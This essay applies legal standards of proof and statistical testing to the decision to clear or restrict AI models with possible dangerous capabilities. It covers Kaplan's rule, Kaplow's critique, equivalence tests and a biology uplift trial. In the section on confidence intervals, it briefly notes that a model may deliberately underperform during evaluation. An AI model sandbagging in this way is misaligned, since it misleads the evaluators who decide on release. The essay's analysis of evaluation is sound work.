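Suppose clearing a dangerous model does ten times as much harm as restricting a safe one, which counts as one unit of harm. If a model has a 6 percent chance of being dangerous, the expected harm is 0.6 units from clearing it and 0.94 from restricting it, so it should be cleared. At 15 percent, the figures are 1.5 and 0.85, so it should be restricted. The expected harms are equal when the chance is one in eleven, or about 9.1 percent.

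| Cost ratio (L) | Restrict if the probability of danger exceeds | Required probability of safety | Closest legal counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | Preponderance of the evidence |
| 3 | 25% | 75% | Clear and convincing evidence |
| 10 | 9.1% | 91% | Beyond reasonable doubt (Blackstone's ratio) |
| 100 | 1% | 99% | Stricter than most judges' idea of reasonable doubt |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% | None |

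Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio fits the third row. If it means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict when the probability of guilt is at least 91 percent, which is almost exactly the figure that judges give on average. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) mentions Voltaire, who would have acquitted two guilty people to spare one innocent person, and Benjamin Franklin, who would have acquitted a hundred. Under Kaplan's rule, Voltaire's ratio gives a threshold of 67 percent and Franklin's gives 99 percent.

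In *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) find it curious that courts refuse to define reasonable doubt but readily endorse precise ratios like Blackstone's. If Kaplan is right, a court that endorses a ratio has already endorsed a percentage. The paper follows the same logic and defines reasonable doubt as the standard that minimises the total expected social cost of false convictions and false acquittals.

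### Which way the ratio points

Blackstone's ratio protects the accused. Applied literally to AI models, it would mean that releasing ten dangerous models is better than holding back one harmless one. L would be one tenth, and a regulator could restrict a model only if it was more than 91 percent likely to be dangerous. Anyone who wants proof of danger beyond a reasonable doubt before a regulator may act implicitly accepts that ratio, which is hard to defend for a model that might help somebody make a pathogen.

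Lawyers and psychologists have sometimes reversed the ratio for future harm. Jellema quotes the psychologist John Monahan, who suggested in 1977 that it might be better to commit ten harmless people to a psychiatric hospital for three days than to let one person go free and kill somebody in that time. On that view, a 9 percent chance that someone is dangerous is enough to justify committing them for three days.

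When L is large, the standard of proof must also be stricter than the criminal standard. A regulator that takes "beyond a reasonable doubt" to mean 90 percent confidence in safety would clear a model with a 9 percent chance of being dangerous. If the regulator thinks a false clearance is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, clearing that model has an expected loss of 90 units, about a hundred times the 0.91 units expected from restricting it. A 90 percent standard is strict enough only if L is about ten or less.

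The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out the values a decision implies. On the rough calculation in the previous section, Anthropic's uplift trial left about a 30 percent chance that Claude Opus 4 was over the company's limit. Adding safeguards at that probability makes sense if missing a dangerous model is more than 2.3 times as bad as running unnecessary classifiers for a while. Almost anyone would agree that it is, which may be why the decision caused so little argument.

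Blackstone's ratio describes the costs of errors, though people often misread it as a forecast of how many errors of each kind there will be. Suppose the evidence leaves each of 100 models with a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. With L at ten, the evaluator clears all of them, with an expected five false clearances and no false alarms. Jellema points out that the numbers of errors also depend on how many defendants are guilty and how good the evidence is, and that courts can't control either through the standard of proof.

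Even a strict standard lets some mistakes through if evaluators use it often enough. MIT OpenCourseWare's handout on Kaplan's article lists repeated use as a reason for concern about his approach. If developers released 50 models a year, each exactly 99 percent likely to be safe, a false clearance would occur every two years on average, and at least one in a decade would be almost certain. With L at 100, that is still no worse than holding back all 50 models every year, but a public that heard "99 percent safe" might not expect a false clearance every two years.

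### Correct decisions matter too

Kaplan's formula counts only mistakes, although releasing a safe and useful model does some good, and so does catching a dangerous one. Laurence Tribe proposed a longer formula in 1971 that covers all four outcomes, and the philosopher Larry Laudan and his co-author Saunders later simplified it. Applied to an AI model, it needs two quantities:

- A is how much better it is to clear a safe model than to restrict it.
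- B is how much better it is to restrict a dangerous model than to clear it.

The evaluator should restrict the model when p is greater than A / (A + B).

Jellema uses an example from the legal scholar Erik Lillquist, who gave a correct acquittal a value of 0, a correct conviction 1, a false acquittal −1 and a false conviction −10. In a criminal trial, A is the difference in value between acquitting and convicting an innocent person, which is 10, and B is the difference between convicting and acquitting a guilty one, which is 2. The jury should convict if the probability of guilt is at least A/(A + B), which is 10/12, or 83 percent. Kaplan's formula gives 91 percent, so valuing a correct conviction at 1 instead of 0 lowers the standard by eight percentage points.

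Laudan and Saunders looked for a consensus on these values in *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof* and found plenty of room for disagreement. According to Jellema, they listed proposals that all made a false conviction ten times as bad as a false acquittal, yet the resulting standards ranged from 55 to 95 percent. They thought some plausible values would even put the standard below 50 percent.

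The same thing happens with AI models. In this table, a false alarm always has a value of −1 and a false clearance −10, and the other values are made up to show the effect:

| Assumption | Value of a correct clearance | Value of a correct warning | Required probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only mistakes count | 0 | 0 | 91% |
| Safeguards cost the same whether or not the model needs them | 0 | −1 | 90% |
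| As above, and releasing a safe model does a lot of good | 4 | −1 | 64% |
| Catching a dangerous model also helps other developers fix theirs | 0 | 10 | 95% |

A ten-to-one ratio between the two mistakes therefore does not determine the standard of proof. Laudan and Saunders showed that the ratio can result from an arbitrary choice of where to put zero on the scale. Subtracting 10 from each of Lillquist's four values leaves the standard at 83 percent but changes the values of the two mistakes from −1 and −10 to −11 and −20, a ratio of less than two to one.

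The solution is to define the cost of each mistake as how much worse it is than the right decision would have been. L is then B divided by A, and Kaplan's short formula gives the same answer as the long one. In the third row of the table, L is 9/5, or 1.8, even though the ratio of the raw values of the two mistakes is ten to one. A claim that a false clearance would be a hundred times as bad as a false alarm may leave out the benefits lost when a good model is not released.

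### Kaplow's objection

Louis Kaplow, an economist and lawyer at Harvard, argues in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that a legal system exists largely to influence what people do before anyone gets to court. People usually set a standard of proof by asking how likely it is that the defendant did it, which he thinks misses this purpose. If courts accept weaker evidence, they deter more harmful acts, but they also discourage useful acts that a court might mistake for harmful ones, which Kaplow calls chilling. Doctors, for instance, may turn away high-risk patients for fear of being sued.

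In Kaplow's model, people go ahead with an act if it is worth more to them than the penalty they expect. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught, times the chance that the court then finds them liable, times the size of the penalty. A lower standard of proof raises the chance of being found liable for harmful and harmless acts alike, so it deters some of both. The standard is best set where the benefit lost by lowering it slightly further would equal the harm prevented. Finding that point requires knowing how many people are close to changing their minds about whether to act, which has almost nothing to do with whether a particular defendant is guilty. Weak evidence should be enough when the harm is extreme and easy to deter and few useful acts resemble it, but courts should insist on strong evidence when the harm is mild and the offenders won't be deterred anyway.

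If a law deterred every offender but courts occasionally made mistakes, everyone they convicted would be innocent, and the ratio of correct to mistaken convictions would be zero. A higher standard of proof can also lead to more wrongful convictions, because weaker deterrence means more crimes, more investigations and more innocent people caught up in them.

Kaplow also criticises the usual argument for the criminal standard, which is that the stakes are high. High stakes make wrongful acquittals worse as well as wrongful convictions, and if both become worse in the same proportion, the balance between them doesn't change. People who want strict standards for AI often make the same argument, but high stakes justify a strict standard of safety only if there is more to lose from releasing a dangerous model than from holding back a safe one.

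Releasing a model, however, is mostly the kind of decision that Kaplow treats as an exception. When officials grant a driving licence, approve a drug or allow a merger, they are deciding whether something may happen in future. Kaplow thinks they should make these decisions as doctors do, by weighing how likely a patient is to have a disease and what the treatment would do to people with and without it. A driving examiner should be much surer about somebody who will carry hazardous materials than about an ordinary driver.

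Kaplow's version of this sum leads back to Kaplan. Suppose releasing a model brings a benefit b whether or not the model is dangerous, and releasing a dangerous one also does harm H. Restricting a dangerous model gains H − b, and restricting a safe one loses b, so L is (H − b) / b. Kaplan's rule then simplifies to:

restrict when p > b / H

This is equivalent to the expected harm, pH, being greater than the benefit. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis therefore sets the standard of proof, which is expressed as a percentage.

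Kaplow adds that many real decisions are mixed. For example, the standard for approving drugs also affects how much companies spend on developing them, so officials have to weigh both kinds of effect. The same is true of AI. *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* lists product launches among the private decisions that require someone to choose a burden of proof. A developer that expects to have to show 99 percent safety may build better safeguards, but it may also look less hard for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would be expensive. If the standard binds only careful developers, it may slow them down while others continue, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its old rule. L leaves out all of these effects unless someone adds them.

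### The replies to Kaplow

In the most direct reply, *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, the legal scholars Ronald Allen and Alex Stein first object that nobody could collect the information Kaplow needs. A trespasser, for example, might stroll across a field, park there for a romantic evening, dump clean soil or dump toxic waste, and each act has different harms and benefits. Officials would have to work these out for every kind of conduct. People would then change their behaviour to take advantage of the new standards, and the officials would have to start again.

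Allen and Stein's second objection is that strong evidence can still leave a claim improbable. They imagine a disease that affects one person in a thousand and a test that wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy people. Among a thousand people, the test flags the one who is ill and about ten who aren't, so a person who tests positive has only about a 9 percent chance of being ill. A rule based only on the strength of the evidence would give the wrong answer here.

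They also argue that the law already weighs harm against benefit elsewhere. Negligence law, for example, penalises people for failing to take precautions whose benefits outweighed their burdens. The standard of proof is then needed only to decide whether somebody broke the rule, and a preponderance standard minimises mistakes in that decision, at least under certain conditions.

The first reply is weaker for AI than for trespass, because there are only a few leading developers and a few capability thresholds, though it is still hard to predict how the developers would respond. The second has little force for AI, because Kaplow explicitly says that the proportion of harmful applicants matters a great deal for licences and similar decisions. The third depends on having good rules. Negligence law has had centuries to develop, whereas California's SB 53 lets developers set their own capability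 thresholds. Until legislators write more detailed rules about which risks are acceptable, whoever sets the standard of proof has to do more of the weighing.

A focus on incentives may still support the ordinary standards. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error*, an economic study published before Kaplow's article, concludes that the common-law standard may be the best one for encouraging good behaviour, even though it does not minimise the number of errors.

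### When the harm is extinction

Some people think that no benefit could justify any risk of human extinction. In Kaplan's formula, this view makes L infinite and the required probability of safety 100 percent. No evidence can establish safety with certainty, so the standard amounts to a permanent ban.

An infinite L also fails if restricting a model carries some risk of extinction. The restriction might let a less careful developer get ahead, or leave nobody with the tool that would have stopped a pandemic. Both mistakes then count as infinitely harmful, and the ratio of their harms is undefined. Someone who refuses to assign extinction a finite value can still choose whichever option makes it less likely, but all other harms and benefits then matter only when the options carry the same risk of extinction.

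With a finite price, a lot depends on the chance that a dangerous model, once released, actually leads to disaster. A model could have a dangerous capability for years without anyone managing to kill people with it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that releasing a model now instead of in three months would save 100 lives through faster medical research. The formula b / H then gives these required probabilities of safety:

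| Chance that a dangerous model, if released, leads to disaster | Disaster kills 1 million people | Disaster kills all 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | No proof needed | 98.75% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 99.999% |
| 1 in 10 | 99.9% | 99.99999% |

In the top left cell, the expected death toll from a dangerous model is one person, so releasing it would save lives on balance even if everyone knew it was dangerous. The standard required in the bottom right cell is far higher than any court has required. Nobody can measure the chances in the left-hand column precisely, so two evaluators could agree about every test result and the value of a human life, yet one might require 90 percent confidence and the other 99.9 percent.

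Eight billion may also be the wrong number. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a war that killed everyone would be much worse than one that killed 99 percent of people, because it would also prevent all the generations that might have followed. If those future people count, the figures in the right-hand column are too low. Other philosophers deny that anyone loses out by never existing. Better evaluations won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about ethics.

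If a developer cannot establish the required probability of safety, it can try to reduce the harm instead. If safeguards cut the chance of a million deaths from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, the required probability of safety falls from 99.9 to 90 percent. Being able to correct mistakes also reduces harm. Jellema notes that regular reviews make preventive detention less harmful, because people who were wrongly detained can be released. Similarly, a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours. Wrongly clearing a model does more harm if its weights are already on thousands of computers, because nobody can recall it.

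### When delay costs lives

The 100 lives lost to delay in that example affect the standard as much as the million lost in the disaster. If the delay led to 500 deaths instead, the required probability of safety in the middle row would drop from 90 percent to 50 percent. Drug regulators face the same problem. Kaplow points out that an agency may approve a drug that helps fewer than half of patients if the benefit is dramatic and the side effects are mild.

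The weight that delay deserves also depends on whose lives count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years if all future lives count equally. That trade would make no sense to someone who cares only about people alive today, because all of them would die before the delay ended.

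In practice, the delay is often shorter or narrower than the argument suggests. The relevant number is the lives lost because of a particular restriction. A filter that blocks detailed questions about pathogens doesn't affect most medical uses, so a false alarm does little harm, L is large, and a small probability of danger is enough to justify the filter. Withholding the whole model for a year may require much stronger evidence of danger.

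Courts can seldom choose from a range of responses, although *Convicting with Reasonable Doubt* (Teichman, 2018) argues that criminal law already uses several doctrines to match the penalty to the strength of the evidence. AI developers can do this openly by adding cheap safeguards early and saving expensive ones until there is stronger evidence of danger.

Competition can reduce both costs of error, so L may hardly change. If a rival will release a similar model next month, patients lose only a month by waiting, but the restriction also prevents only a month of danger. A developer that considers its rivals when estimating the benefits of a restriction should also consider them when estimating what patients lose.

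### When people disagree about the costs

Surveys have not produced an agreed L, even for more familiar risks. Jellema describes a 2011 study by Nicholas Scurich and Richard John, who asked former mental patients and psychiatrists about the use of restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The typical former patient thought one unnecessary restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it, while the typical psychiatrist thought one failure was as bad as seven unnecessary restraints. By Kaplan's rule, the patients should want a 99.3 percent probability of danger before staff use a restraint, and the psychiatrists only 12.5 percent.

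Judges also disagree about how likely violence has to be before they would briefly commit someone to a hospital. In another study, their answers ranged from 1 to 56 percent.

The patients and doctors each seem to have given more weight to the mistake they had seen up close. AI developers may well do the same. A false alarm mostly hurts the developer, through lost sales and wasted work, while most of the harm from a false clearance would fall on strangers. A company that honestly tries to weigh the two could therefore set L much lower than the public would.

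Jellema gives up on finding a consensus and suggests working back and forth between values and conclusions. He first applies Monahan's ten-to-one ratio to a fictional scheme that detains repeat violent offenders for up to two years. This gives a standard of about 10 percent, which he thinks is far too low. He then notices that Monahan was comparing three days in hospital with a killing, revises the values, and gets about 50 percent.

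This is a good way to catch a careless number, but it also makes it easy to adjust the values until they give the answer one wanted. A further problem for AI is that people's sense of a reasonable standard comes largely from courts, where one case affects a few people. A requirement of 99.9 percent may sound excessive only because courts have never had to decide whether to risk a million deaths.

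Some legal scholars want legislators to fix L in advance, because similar cases will get different answers if everyone who applies a standard can choose their own ratio. Jellema calculates that the standard could vary between 9 and 91 percent if the ratio ranged from 10:1 to 1:10. Kaplan, however, expected the required probability of guilt to vary with the crime and even the defendant. Laudan (2018), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, would lower the standard for serial offenders, since acquitting them by mistake does more harm.

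If nobody sets the standard of proof explicitly, the people who design the test may choose it without saying so. Jellema gives the example of HART, a tool that estimates how likely people are to reoffend. Its designers deliberately made it more likely to overestimate risk than to underestimate it, because they considered underestimates worse. A judge who reads only the label "high risk" cannot see that choice. Similarly, an evaluator who reports that a model "does not cross the threshold" has already decided how bad it would be to clear a dangerous model.

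Evaluators could avoid this by reporting a probability and leaving L to whoever makes the decision. People would then often agree about what to do even if they disagreed about the costs. If everyone's L is between 10 and 100, they will all clear a model with less than a 1 percent chance of being dangerous and all restrict one with more than a 9.1 percent chance. The choice of L matters only between those figures. At 4 percent, someone with an L of 10 would clear the model and someone with an L of 100 would restrict it. More testing would help only if it moved the probability out of that range.

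## Is 95 percent confidence the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt?

Kaplan's rule requires the probability that a model is dangerous, but most studies report something else, such as a p-value or a 95 percent confidence interval. A result with "95 percent confidence" may therefore not meet even the civil standard, although judges put proof beyond reasonable doubt at only about 90 percent.

Lawyers also make the opposite mistake. According to the defence lawyer who blogs as Bexis (2007), people who sue drug companies often argue that judges should exclude experts who insist on 95 percent confidence, because a civil court needs only 51 percent certainty. Bexis calls this argument "hogwash" because the confidence level has nothing to do with the burden of proof.

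### What the 95 percent refers to

A significance test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a claim that researchers assume is true and then try to contradict with data. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The *significance level* is how often the test would flag a model that lacks the capability, and researchers usually set it at 5 percent. *Power* is how often the test would flag a model that has the capability, and the usual target is 80 percent. Both figures describe the test's error rates, and evaluators can work them out without knowing how common dangerous models are.

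The *p-value*, which is calculated from the data, is the probability of getting data at least as extreme if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below the significance level. *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter of the reference manual for American judges, uses the trial of the paediatrician Benjamin Spock as an example. His jury came from a panel of 350 people, only 102 of them women. If the clerk had picked people at random from a population that was half female, the chance of so large an imbalance would have been about four in a quadrillion. If the panel had included 155 women, the p-value would have been about 4 percent.

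That 4 percent would not be the probability that the clerk picked at random. If a reliable computer had chosen the names, 155 women would be mild bad luck. If the clerk had a history of leaving women out, few people would believe it was chance, even though the p-value would be the same.

Judges sometimes confuse 95 percent confidence with proof beyond reasonable doubt. In a 2005 case about the diet supplement ephedra, Judge Jed Rakoff wrote that a p-value of .05 means there is "one chance in twenty" that sampling error caused the result. Schachtman Law's *Scientific illiteracy among the judiciary* reports that he then argued that requiring statistical significance would raise the civil burden of proof.

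People can misread confidence intervals in a similar way. A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 percent of repeated studies. As Kaye and Stern point out, this doesn't mean there is a 95 percent probability that the true value lies in the particular interval a study reports. The interval also accounts only for random error. If evaluators prompt a model badly, or the model deliberately underperforms, the interval can be narrow and still miss the model's true capability.

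Even the stated error rate may be wrong. Many evaluators use a language model to grade answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that significance tests on such grades produce too many false positives. On many measures of agreement, this risk was highest when the AI grader agreed almost perfectly with human graders.

### From error rates to a probability

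A legal standard of proof concerns how probable a claim is given the evidence. Calculating this from the error rates also requires the prior probability, which is how probable the claim was before the test.

If evaluators test 1,000 models and 100 of them have a dangerous capability, the prior is 10 percent. A test with a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power would flag 80 of the 100 dangerous models and 45 of the 900 harmless ones. Of the 125 flagged models, 64 percent would be dangerous. Of the 875 that pass, 20 (2.3 percent) would be dangerous. If 500 of the 1,000 models had the capability, 94 percent of the flagged models and 17 percent of those that pass would be dangerous.

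| Prior probability of danger | Test result | Probability of danger afterwards | Highest standard met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Positive | 64% | Danger, by a preponderance |
| 10% | Negative | 2.3% | Safety, beyond reasonable doubt |
| 50% | Positive | 94% | Danger, beyond reasonable doubt |
| 50% | Negative | 17% | Safety, by clear and convincing evidence |

A result that is "significant at the 5 percent level" can therefore correspond to the lowest legal standard or the highest, depending on the prior. If the prior probability of danger is 10 percent, the models are 90 percent likely to be safe before the test. A negative result raises that to 97.7 percent, which is still too low for someone who requires 99 percent because they think a false clearance is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm.

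The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of a test result as evidence, separately from the prior. A positive result is 16 times as probable if the model has the capability as it is if the model lacks it (80 percent divided by 5 percent), so it raises prior odds of one to nine to 16 to nine, a probability of 64 percent. For a negative result the ratio is about 0.21. A ratio of 1 would mean that the result was no evidence either way, and some reassuring results have ratios close to 1. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a ratio of 0.77 for 520 prompts without a harmful answer, when the question is whether the harm rate is one in 1,000 or one in 2,000.

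The factor of 16 is an average over all significant results, including overwhelming ones, and a result that only just reaches significance is much weaker evidence. In a standard one-sided test with 80 percent power and random errors that follow a bell curve, such a result is only about 2.7 times as probable if the model is dangerous as if it is not. It raises a 10 percent prior to 23 percent and a 50 percent prior to 73 percent. An evaluator who declares a model dangerous after every significant result is therefore using a 23 percent standard of proof in one case and a 73 percent standard in the other. By Kaplan's rule, the 23 percent standard makes sense if a false clearance is about three times as bad as a false alarm. The 73 percent standard makes sense if a false alarm is nearly three times as bad as a false clearance, and few evaluators would choose that standard deliberately.

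Kaye (1987), in *Apples and Oranges*, makes a similar argument with an invented lawsuit over a computer chip. The chip came from one of two machines. Exactly half of the chips from one machine work, and 60 percent of those from the other. The seller tests 100 chips from the same batch to find out which machine made them. Kaye compares three rules, assuming that the worse machine makes twice as many batches:

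- A test at the 5 percent significance level credits the better machine only if at least 58 chips work. It gives the wrong answer 15 percent of the time.
- A test that makes the two kinds of error equally likely gives the wrong answer 16 percent of the time.
- A rule that picks whichever machine is more probable, given the sample and the prior, gives the wrong answer 14 percent of the time.

The differences are small in this example, but no rule can make fewer errors in total than the last one, which is how Kaye interprets a preponderance of the evidence. He was replying to Neil Cohen, a law professor who wanted to equalise the two error rates to treat both sides alike. Kaye compared Cohen's method to looking for the shortest route from Oxford to Cambridge on a map of London, and argued that how often each mistake happens is a separate matter from how serious it is.

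A result at 95 percent confidence is sometimes also 95 percent likely to be correct. If a model has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous before the test, and the test's false positive and false negative rates are both 5 percent, then a model that tests positive is 95 percent likely to be dangerous and one that tests negative is 95 percent likely to be safe.

In Kaye's example, the prior comes from factory records. No such records exist for AI models, so a developer and its critics may start from very different priors. This is a good reason to keep significance tests, because both sides can check an error rate without agreeing on a prior. Mayo and Hand (2022), in *Statistical significance and its critics*, defend the tests and argue that the main criticisms come from misunderstanding them. But whoever decides on a release still needs a prior. A company that clears every model that tests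 negative, without discussing priors, is acting as if the prior were low enough for a negative result to suffice.

### Who benefits from a weak study

In these examples, the null hypothesis was that the model is harmless. That choice decides who benefits when a study is too small.

Suppose ten novices attempt a laboratory task with only the internet, and ten others attempt it with an AI model as well. One person in the first group succeeds, and three in the second. The success rate is three times as high with the model, but the p-value is about .29. If the null hypothesis is "no uplift", the developer can report that it found no significant uplift and release the model. If the null hypothesis is instead "the model makes novices at least five times as likely to succeed", the developer needs data that contradict it, which a trial of 20 people can't provide. Even if only one person in each group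 had succeeded, the data would still be compatible with a fivefold effect.

A developer therefore has little reason to run a large trial when the null hypothesis is "no uplift". In the extreme case, a trial with no participants would never find significant uplift. Small groups are common in this field. For example, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited ten people without a science or engineering background for written tasks and 47 people with such a background for coding tasks.

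The usual error rates also favour the developer. Researchers limit false positives to 5 percent or less but accept a 20 percent chance of missing a real effect, which the statistician Richard Royall, quoted in Alexander Etz's *Edwards, Lindman, and Savage (1963) on why the p-value is still so dominant*, called "a mild peculiarity". This convention protects patients from useless drugs in a drug trial, but in a dangerous capability evaluation with "no uplift" as the null hypothesis, it gives a model that does provide uplift a 20 percent chance of being cleared.

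Suppose the evaluators swap the hypotheses but keep the same error rates, so that 5 percent of dangerous models pass and 20 percent of harmless ones fail. If a model was equally likely to be safe or dangerous before the test, a pass now makes it 94 percent likely to be safe, up from 83 percent before the swap. This meets the criminal standard of proof for safety, while 83 percent met only the intermediate standard.

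Very large studies have the opposite problem, because even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, had more than 11,000 paired trials. At that size, a test would reject the hypothesis of no effect even if the effect were far too small to matter. With enough participants, evaluators could find statistically significant uplift from a model that raised novices' success rate from 10 to 10.5 percent.

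### How to show that an effect is small

Researchers who want to show that an effect is small can use an *equivalence test*:

1. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, the largest effect that would not matter. They might decide that a model may change the success rate by less than a factor of two in either direction.
2. They take as null hypotheses that the effect is outside the margin. One is that the model at least doubles the success rate, and the other is that it at least halves it.
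3. They test each null hypothesis separately, usually at the 5 percent level.
4. They conclude that the effect is small only if the data contradict both.

Checking whether a 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin gives the same answer. The interval is 90 percent because each of the two tests leaves out 5 percent at one end.

Only the upper limit matters for dangerous capabilities, because a model that makes novices worse at virology is not a safety concern. So evaluators can run just one of the two tests. Drug researchers call the one-sided version a *non-inferiority test* and use it to show that a new drug is not worse than an old one by more than a set margin.

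Suppose 20 of 200 people succeed with the internet and 22 of 200 with a model. The success rate is 1.1 times as high with the model, and the upper end of the 90 percent interval is about 1.8, so the evaluators can rule out a doubling. If five of 50 succeed in each group, the ratio is lower, at 1.0, but the upper end is about 2.7, so the evaluators can't rule out a doubling.

A developer could still choose a convenient margin after seeing the results. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* avoids this by reporting the tightest margin that the data support, which would be 1.8 and 2.7 in the two examples. Readers can then compare the figure with their own limits. But Mayo argues in *Rejecting Statistical Significance Tests* that it is harder to hold researchers to account for searching their data for a better result if no thresholds were fixed in advance. A developer that published only the tightest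 margin could decide afterwards that it was tight enough. It would be better to fix the limit beforehand and also publish the tightest margin.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for uplift trials based on the principle that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. Under these rules, researchers should recruit enough people for at least 95 percent power, at the 5 percent significance level, to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase in performance. If they find no significant effect, they should run an equivalence test before claiming that the model is safe.

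Raising a trial's power from 80 to 95 percent takes roughly 75 percent more participants and mostly makes negative results more trustworthy. If the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 50 percent, the probability that it is dangerous after a negative result falls from 17 to 5 percent, while the probability after a positive result rises only from 94 to 95 percent. But a fivefold increase is a generous limit. Anthropic's limit for Claude Opus 4 was 2.8 times, and a trial with 95 percent power to detect a fivefold increase would miss a threefold increase between a quarter and a third of the time.

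Vaccaro and colleagues also want lenient corrections for multiple tests. Evaluators who run 20 independent tests on a harmless model at the 5 percent level have a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. But with 20 tests, this would cut each test's power, its chance of detecting a real danger, from 80 to about 37 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend publishing both the corrected and uncorrected p-values.

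This difficulty is smaller when the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous. If evaluators clear a model only when all 20 tests rule out danger, a model with any of the dangerous capabilities has at most a 5 percent chance of passing, even without a correction for multiple testing. However, more harmless models will fail, because they also have to pass every test. If each test clears a harmless model 95 percent of the time and the tests are independent, about 36 percent of harmless models will pass all 20.

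### The 2026 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help in a physical biology laboratory, which shows how much these choices matter. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

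The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62 and a p-value of .759. If the null hypothesis is "no uplift", this result doesn't reject it, so the models look harmless.

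However, the trial had much less power than Hong and colleagues planned. They had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to succeed, which would have given 90 percent power. So few people succeeded that, by their later calculation, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose someone had thought the models were equally likely to have doubled the odds or to have had no effect. Learning only that the result was "not significant" should reduce their probability of a doubling from 50 to 40 percent.

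The confidence interval is more informative because it reflects the AI group's slightly worse performance. It easily excludes a fivefold increase, the example that Vaccaro and colleagues give. It narrowly excludes a 2.8-fold increase, although Anthropic set that limit for scores on written plans, not success in a laboratory. It does not exclude a doubling, and neither would a 90 percent interval, which would reach about 2.2. The models would therefore pass an equivalence test with a margin of five but not one with a margin of two.

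In cell culture, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, with a p-value of .059. The difference was statistically significant among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions. For all participants, the interval for the ratio of the two success rates was 0.97 to 1.62. This excludes a doubling, which was already impossible because 55 percent of the internet group succeeded. For producing the virus, which few people managed, the interval extends to 3.29. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

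Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from a prior and updates it with the data. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent *credible interval* from 0.74 to 2.62. Unlike a confidence interval, a credible interval gives the probability that the true value lies inside it, if the model's assumptions are right, so it can be compared with a legal standard. The table below uses a rough calculation from the published interval, which assumes that the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve.

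| Claim about a typical task | Approximate probability | Highest standard met |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes success more likely | 85% | Clear and convincing |
| The increase is less than 1.5 times | 59% | Preponderance |
| The increase is less than 2 times | 87% | Clear and convincing |
| The increase is less than 3 times | 99% | Beyond reasonable doubt |

The same trial thus gives clear and convincing evidence that the models helped novices but less than doubled their chances of success. A developer and a critic could each accurately quote a different one of these findings. For the core tasks, the upper end of the 95 percent interval is about seven extra successes per 100 novices, which may be tolerable if only a handful of people ever try and alarming if thousands do.

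These probabilities apply to mid-2025 models used by people with four hours of training in using them. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial can help evaluators choose a prior for a newer model, but they would need new evidence to update it.

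## How much testing does it take to show that a capability is absent?

A success that evaluators can reproduce shows that a model has a capability, but failures only put an upper limit on how often the model is likely to succeed under the conditions of the test. A model that has failed to break into a practice server 300 times, for example, might still succeed on the 301st try.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) goes further and argues that evaluations cannot put an upper limit on a model's abilities, because nobody can tell whether better prompting would have revealed more. Both papers are about what a model could do at its best. Statistics can answer the narrower question of how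 often a model succeeds when tested in one particular way, but even that can take tens of thousands of trials.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model has a fixed chance p of succeeding on each trial, and the result of one trial doesn't affect the next. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result, meaning one with no successes, would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

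(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

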